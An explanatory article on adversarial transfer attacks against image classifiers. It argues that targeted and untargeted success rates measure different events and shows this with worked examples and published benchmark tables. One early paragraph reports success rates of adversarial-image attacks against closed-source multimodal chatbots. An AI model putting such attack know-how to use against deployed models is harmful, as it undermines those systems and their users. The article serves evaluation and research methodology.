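Another approach trains a separate generator network for each target class, which then produces perturbations without further optimisation. TTP is the best-known example. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its success rate was 79.6 percent at ε = 16, compared with 75.9 percent for the Logit attack, but at ε = 8 the Logit attack did better, with 44.5 percent to TTP's 37.5. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds AaF, a fine-tuning stage that averages along the way, to the Logit attack. On the same pair of models, the combination matched TTP at ε = 16 and outperformed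 it at ε = 8, with 44.8 percent to TTP's 38.6. The paper also reports that a slightly robust ResNet-50 is usually a better surrogate for targeted attacks than an ordinary one. From the robust version, the Logit attack succeeded against Inception v3 on 26.1 percent of images without AaF and 34.2 percent with it.

Some targeted attacks now aim at commercial chatbots that accept images. They try to make the model respond as if it had been given a second image, rather than predict one of ImageNet's labels, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of ImageNet attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested such an attack on six models, including GPT-5.4, with 100 pairs of images for each. The mean success rate rose from 69.5 percent at 100 iterations to 85.5 at 300, then was 82.5 at 400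 and 84.5 at 500. All six models showed the rise to 300, but the later differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper kept 300 iterations as its default because of these scores, which were measured on the victim models and would not be available to a transfer attacker.

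## Why untargeted and targeted success rates cannot be compared

The same images, tested on the same victim model, can have a targeted success rate of 5 percent and an untargeted success rate of 45 percent. The two rates measure different events, so the difference between them does not show that one attack is stronger than another.

### Two ways to count one set of images

On ImageNet, any of 999 wrong labels counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 images, each with its own target label, and the victim classifies them as follows:

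| Victim's label | Images | Untargeted success? | Targeted success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true label | 550 | no | no |
| A wrong label other than the target | 400 | yes | no |
| The target label | 50 | yes | yes |
| Success rate | | 45% | 5% |

The target is always a wrong label, so every target hit is also an error. On any one set of images, the targeted rate therefore cannot exceed the untargeted rate. If U is the untargeted rate, T the targeted rate and h the share of errors that land on the target, then

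T = U × h

In the example, h is 50 ÷ 450, or 11 percent. A new attack could double T to 10 percent either by causing 900 errors with the same h or by steering 100 of the same 450 errors to the target. Only the second attack steers a larger share of its errors to the target, but T is the same for both.

When an attack makes separate images for each goal, its targeted success rate can exceed its untargeted one. Wang and colleagues ran L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine, once for each goal. Visformer, a transformer victim, misclassified 88.0 percent of the untargeted images and gave the chosen label to 93.6 percent of the targeted ones. It therefore misclassified at least 93.6 percent of the targeted images, so the targeted run was the better untargeted attack on that victim. The goal may not be the reason, because the targeted run had 300 iterations and the untargeted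 run had ten.

### Success without an effective attack

A victim model's errors on clean images count as untargeted successes but almost never match the target label. If the victim misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images and the researcher draws each target at random from the 999 wrong labels, those errors add 20 percentage points to the untargeted success rate but produce only 0.2 targeted successes on average, or 0.02 percent. The average would be higher for targets that resemble the true class, such as lynx for a cat.

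An attack can also achieve a high untargeted success rate, but not a high targeted one, by ruining the image. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made each class the target for exactly one photograph. If a victim model classified every altered photograph as a jellyfish, the untargeted rate would be 99.9 percent and the targeted rate 0.1 percent.

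The meaning of a targeted success rate also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, each image has only nine wrong labels. If targets were chosen at random and the 450 errors in the example were unrelated to them, 50 errors would still hit their targets on average. The example has exactly 50 hits, so its targeted rate of 5 percent would be no evidence that the attack steers predictions toward the target. With 1,000 classes, 450 unrelated errors would produce 0.45 hits on average, and 50 hits would be about 111 times the number expected by chance.

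### Targeted images scored both ways

Both attack tracks of the 2017 competition used the same 5,000 images and the same perturbation limits. The scores that Kurakin and colleagues published imply that each entry in either track made 525,000 attempts (105 defences times 5,000 images). The winning entries from Dong's team succeeded 410,363 times in the untargeted track and 211,161 times in the targeted one, for scores of 0.782 and 0.402.

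The organisers also scored the defences on images from both tracks, giving a point only for the true label. If an image aimed at "bus" was misclassified as "lynx", neither the attacker nor the defence earned a point. The winning targeted entry's score of 0.402 is therefore a minimum for the error rate it caused.

The entry's success rate is also a poor estimate of targeted transfer. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it designed the entry to attack several widely used networks directly. Some of the entry's success probably came from defences built on those same networks. Every targeted entry had a success rate of zero against at least one defence.

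Two other teams looked at both targeted and untargeted outcomes. One of them, which placed third in the targeted track, found that adversarial images made using a single model almost never caused other models to predict the target class but still lowered those models' accuracy.

Sangxia Huang, who finished second in both attack tracks, applied random geometric transformations to the image when computing gradients for the untargeted attack. In the targeted attack, similar transformations made even the surrogates predict the target class much less often, though the images were usually still misclassified. Huang left the transformations out of the targeted entry. Random resizing and padding did help in the 300-iteration runs by Zhao, Liu and Larson, so Huang's runs may have been too short to benefit, but the difference in transformations may also explain the result.

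Springer and colleagues scored a whole experiment twice, first counting the images classified as the target class and then counting every misclassification of the same images. They made these targeted images by combining momentum, input diversity and translation invariance, with 300 iterations, the logit loss and ε = 16. The surrogates were ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. For each measure, they also plotted the rate on unaltered images, which shows how much of the score requires no attack.

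A small amount of adversarial training improved both rates on every convolutional victim. The targeted rate rose from 40.0 to 78.8 percent on VGG-16 and from 77.9 to 84.0 percent on DenseNet-121. Because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, the untargeted rate on DenseNet-121 must have started at 77.9 percent or higher, leaving at most 22.1 points to gain. The untargeted rate can therefore change little even when many more images reach the target class, because most images already cause errors.

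According to the appendix, the rescored plots use the targeted images, counted differently, although the captions call them "untargeted adversarial examples". The plots therefore show how many errors a targeted attack causes. An attack designed only to cause errors, with a loss based on the true label, might cause more or fewer.

"Targeted" has another meaning in some work on transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) calls transfer targeted when the surrogate and victim give an altered image the same wrong label, even if nobody chose that label in advance. An untargeted attack that makes both models label a cat as a lynx therefore counts. This measure agrees with the usual targeted rate when the surrogate gives every image its chosen label, because a victim that matches the surrogate then also gives the chosen label. Otherwise the two can differ widely,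 so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

### Separate runs by the same researchers

Dong and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted MI-FGSM with 20 iterations, using six of their seven models as surrogates and the seventh as victim. All seven models classified the 1,000 clean images correctly, so ordinary errors could not inflate the untargeted rate. When the victim was ens3, an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 37.6 percent of images with ε = 16. The targeted attack succeeded on only 0.5 percent, even with ε = 48. With the same ε for both attacks, the gap would probably have been wider.

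The paper's appendix has results for all seven held-out models under an L2 limit. The targeted attacks again had three times the limit of the untargeted ones. The attacks are the L2 versions of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, with untargeted rates in the first three columns of figures and targeted rates in the last three:

| Held-out model | One step, U | Iterative, U | Momentum, U | One step, T | Iterative, T | Momentum, T |
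|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 52.7% | 65.3% | 89.7% | 0.4% | 17.8% | 21.0% |
| Inception v4 | 49.3% | 56.7% | 88.0% | 0.5% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.4% | 54.3% | 86.1% | 0.7% | 16.4% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.6% | 44.7% | 81.4% | 0.4% | 9.2% | 17.4% |
| Inception v3 (ens3), adversarially trained | 35.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Inception v3 (ens4), adversarially trained | 37.5% | 36.4% | 66.5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
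| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 32.4% | 19.9% | 56.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

With momentum, the untargeted rate is four to five times the targeted rate on the normally trained models and about 30 to 37 times on the adversarially trained ones. No fixed factor therefore converts a targeted rate into an untargeted one, even within one laboratory's results for one attack.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues has similar pairs for newer attacks, all with ResNet-50 as surrogate. The printed averages include the surrogate, so the table also gives averages recalculated for the twelve victims:

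| Attack | How it changes the image or model | Printed, U | Printed, T | Ratio | Victims, U | Victims, T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | mixes in a restyled copy | 73.0% | 17.6% | 4.1 | 70.9% | 10.7% | 6.6 |
| BSR | shuffles and rotates blocks | 74.0% | 23.6% | 3.1 | 71.9% | 17.2% | 4.2 |
| DeCoWA | bends the image elastically | 74.4% | 23.8% | 3.1 | 72.9% | 17.4% | 4.2 |
| L2T | learns which transformations to combine | 76.4% | 56.6% | 1.3 | 74.5% | 53.0% | 1.4 |
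| OPS | combines transformations with random perturbations | 91.2% | 37.7% | 2.4 | 90.4% | 33.8% | 2.7 |

Including the surrogate in the average narrows the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates, because most of these attacks succeed on the surrogate almost every time, whether or not they are targeted. Including it raises STM's untargeted average by 2 points and its targeted average by 7.

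The ratios do not measure how much harder the targeted goal is, because the targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations and the untargeted ones for only ten. The untargeted rates also count images that the victim misclassifies without any attack. These errors probably explain much of the gap between L2T's untargeted rate of 48.6 percent and its targeted rate of 0.2 percent on the adversarially trained victim AT.

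The range is much wider for attacks of other types. BFA, which disrupts features inside the surrogate, averaged 71.6 percent untargeted and 4.3 percent targeted. Even on the surrogate, it produced the target on only 24.8 percent of images, so poor transfer does not fully explain its low targeted average. BSR reached the target on the surrogate every time, so its low targeted average comes entirely from poor transfer to the victims.

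The benchmark also includes a plain ensemble attack, which uses MI-FGSM by default. Its reported success rates average 66.8 percent untargeted and 26.2 percent targeted. The untargeted attack used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. The targeted attack probably used the same four, since it succeeds about 99 percent of the time on three of them. If so, almost all of the 26.2 percent average comes from the surrogates. On the other nine models, the averages are 52.2 percent untargeted and 0.3 percent targeted.

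### When the ranking changes with the goal

An attack that is better at causing errors can be worse at producing a chosen label. OPS leads L2T by 15 points in the printed untargeted averages and trails it by 19 in the targeted ones. On the seven victims without defences, OPS falls from first of the five attacks to fourth:

| Attack | Untargeted, seven victims | Targeted, seven victims |
|---|---|---|
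| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% |

OPS's targeted average would be even lower without its surprisingly high results on the defences. It scored 45.2 percent on AT, 36.3 on RS, 48.8 on NRP and 39.1 on DiffPure, while no other attack in the same table exceeded 3 percent on any of them. These figures would look normal as untargeted rates. The evaluation may have counted any misclassification by those models as a success, or OPS may reach the target class more often on defended models than on ordinary ones. The paper gives only the untargeted formula, so these scores are worth rerunning before relying on them.

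The ranking of the older attacks also depends on whether success is untargeted or targeted. In the L2 results from Dong and colleagues, the one-step attack caused more errors than the iterative attack on four of the seven held-out models. The iterative attack produced the target class more often on all seven, although the difference on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 was a single image. Someone who used the untargeted results to choose between the two for a targeted attack on ResNet-152 would choose the wrong one.

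A comparison can also be clear under one measure and inconclusive under the other. Under the L∞ limit, with ens3 as the victim, momentum raised the untargeted rate from 18.6 to 37.6 percent. It raised the targeted rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, a fivefold increase that amounts to only four more images. Even if every image that succeeded without momentum also succeeded with it, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, too high to rule out chance.

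### Comparisons that work

Researchers can compare the two goals if they apply the same measure to both sets of images. Suppose an untargeted and a targeted attack start from the same 1,000 clean images, with these invented results on one victim:

| Images tested | True label | Other wrong label | Target label | Error rate | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
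| From the untargeted attack | 300 | 699 | 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| From the targeted attack | 550 | 400 | 50 | 45.0% | 5.0% |

The untargeted attack caused more errors (70 percent against 45 percent), and the targeted attack produced the chosen labels more often (5 percent against 0.1 percent). Papers usually report the 70 and 5 percent figures, but comparing those two doesn't show which attack did better on either measure.

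A researcher can attribute a difference to the goal alone only if the attacks also use the same surrogate, ε and number of gradient computations. Using the same number of computations can be unfair to targeted attacks, because they need many more iterations than untargeted momentum attacks, whose success rates level off within about ten. A researcher could therefore report one comparison with equal computation and another with each attack at settings chosen on separate victim models.

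Comparing two targeted attacks fairly requires using the same images and the same list of targets, because some targets are much easier to reach than others. Untargeted attacks need no target list, but recording the labels the model assigns to their images shows whether they cause serious errors or only make the model mistake one breed of terrier for another.

The choice of denominator also affects the two measures differently. When measuring errors, it makes sense to keep only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Applying that rule to target hits can discard real successes. If the victim had already classified a cat as a lynx and the attack changed the prediction to the target label, bus, the attack succeeded. The only clean images that would count as hits without an attack are those the victim already assigns to the target. A paper can exclude those from its main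 targeted rate and also report both rates on the correctly classified images, where T cannot exceed U.

Papers should report counts as well as percentages when targeted success rates are low. Five hits in 1,000 images is a rate of 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. Zero hits in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so a result of 0.0 percent does not prove the attack never transfers.
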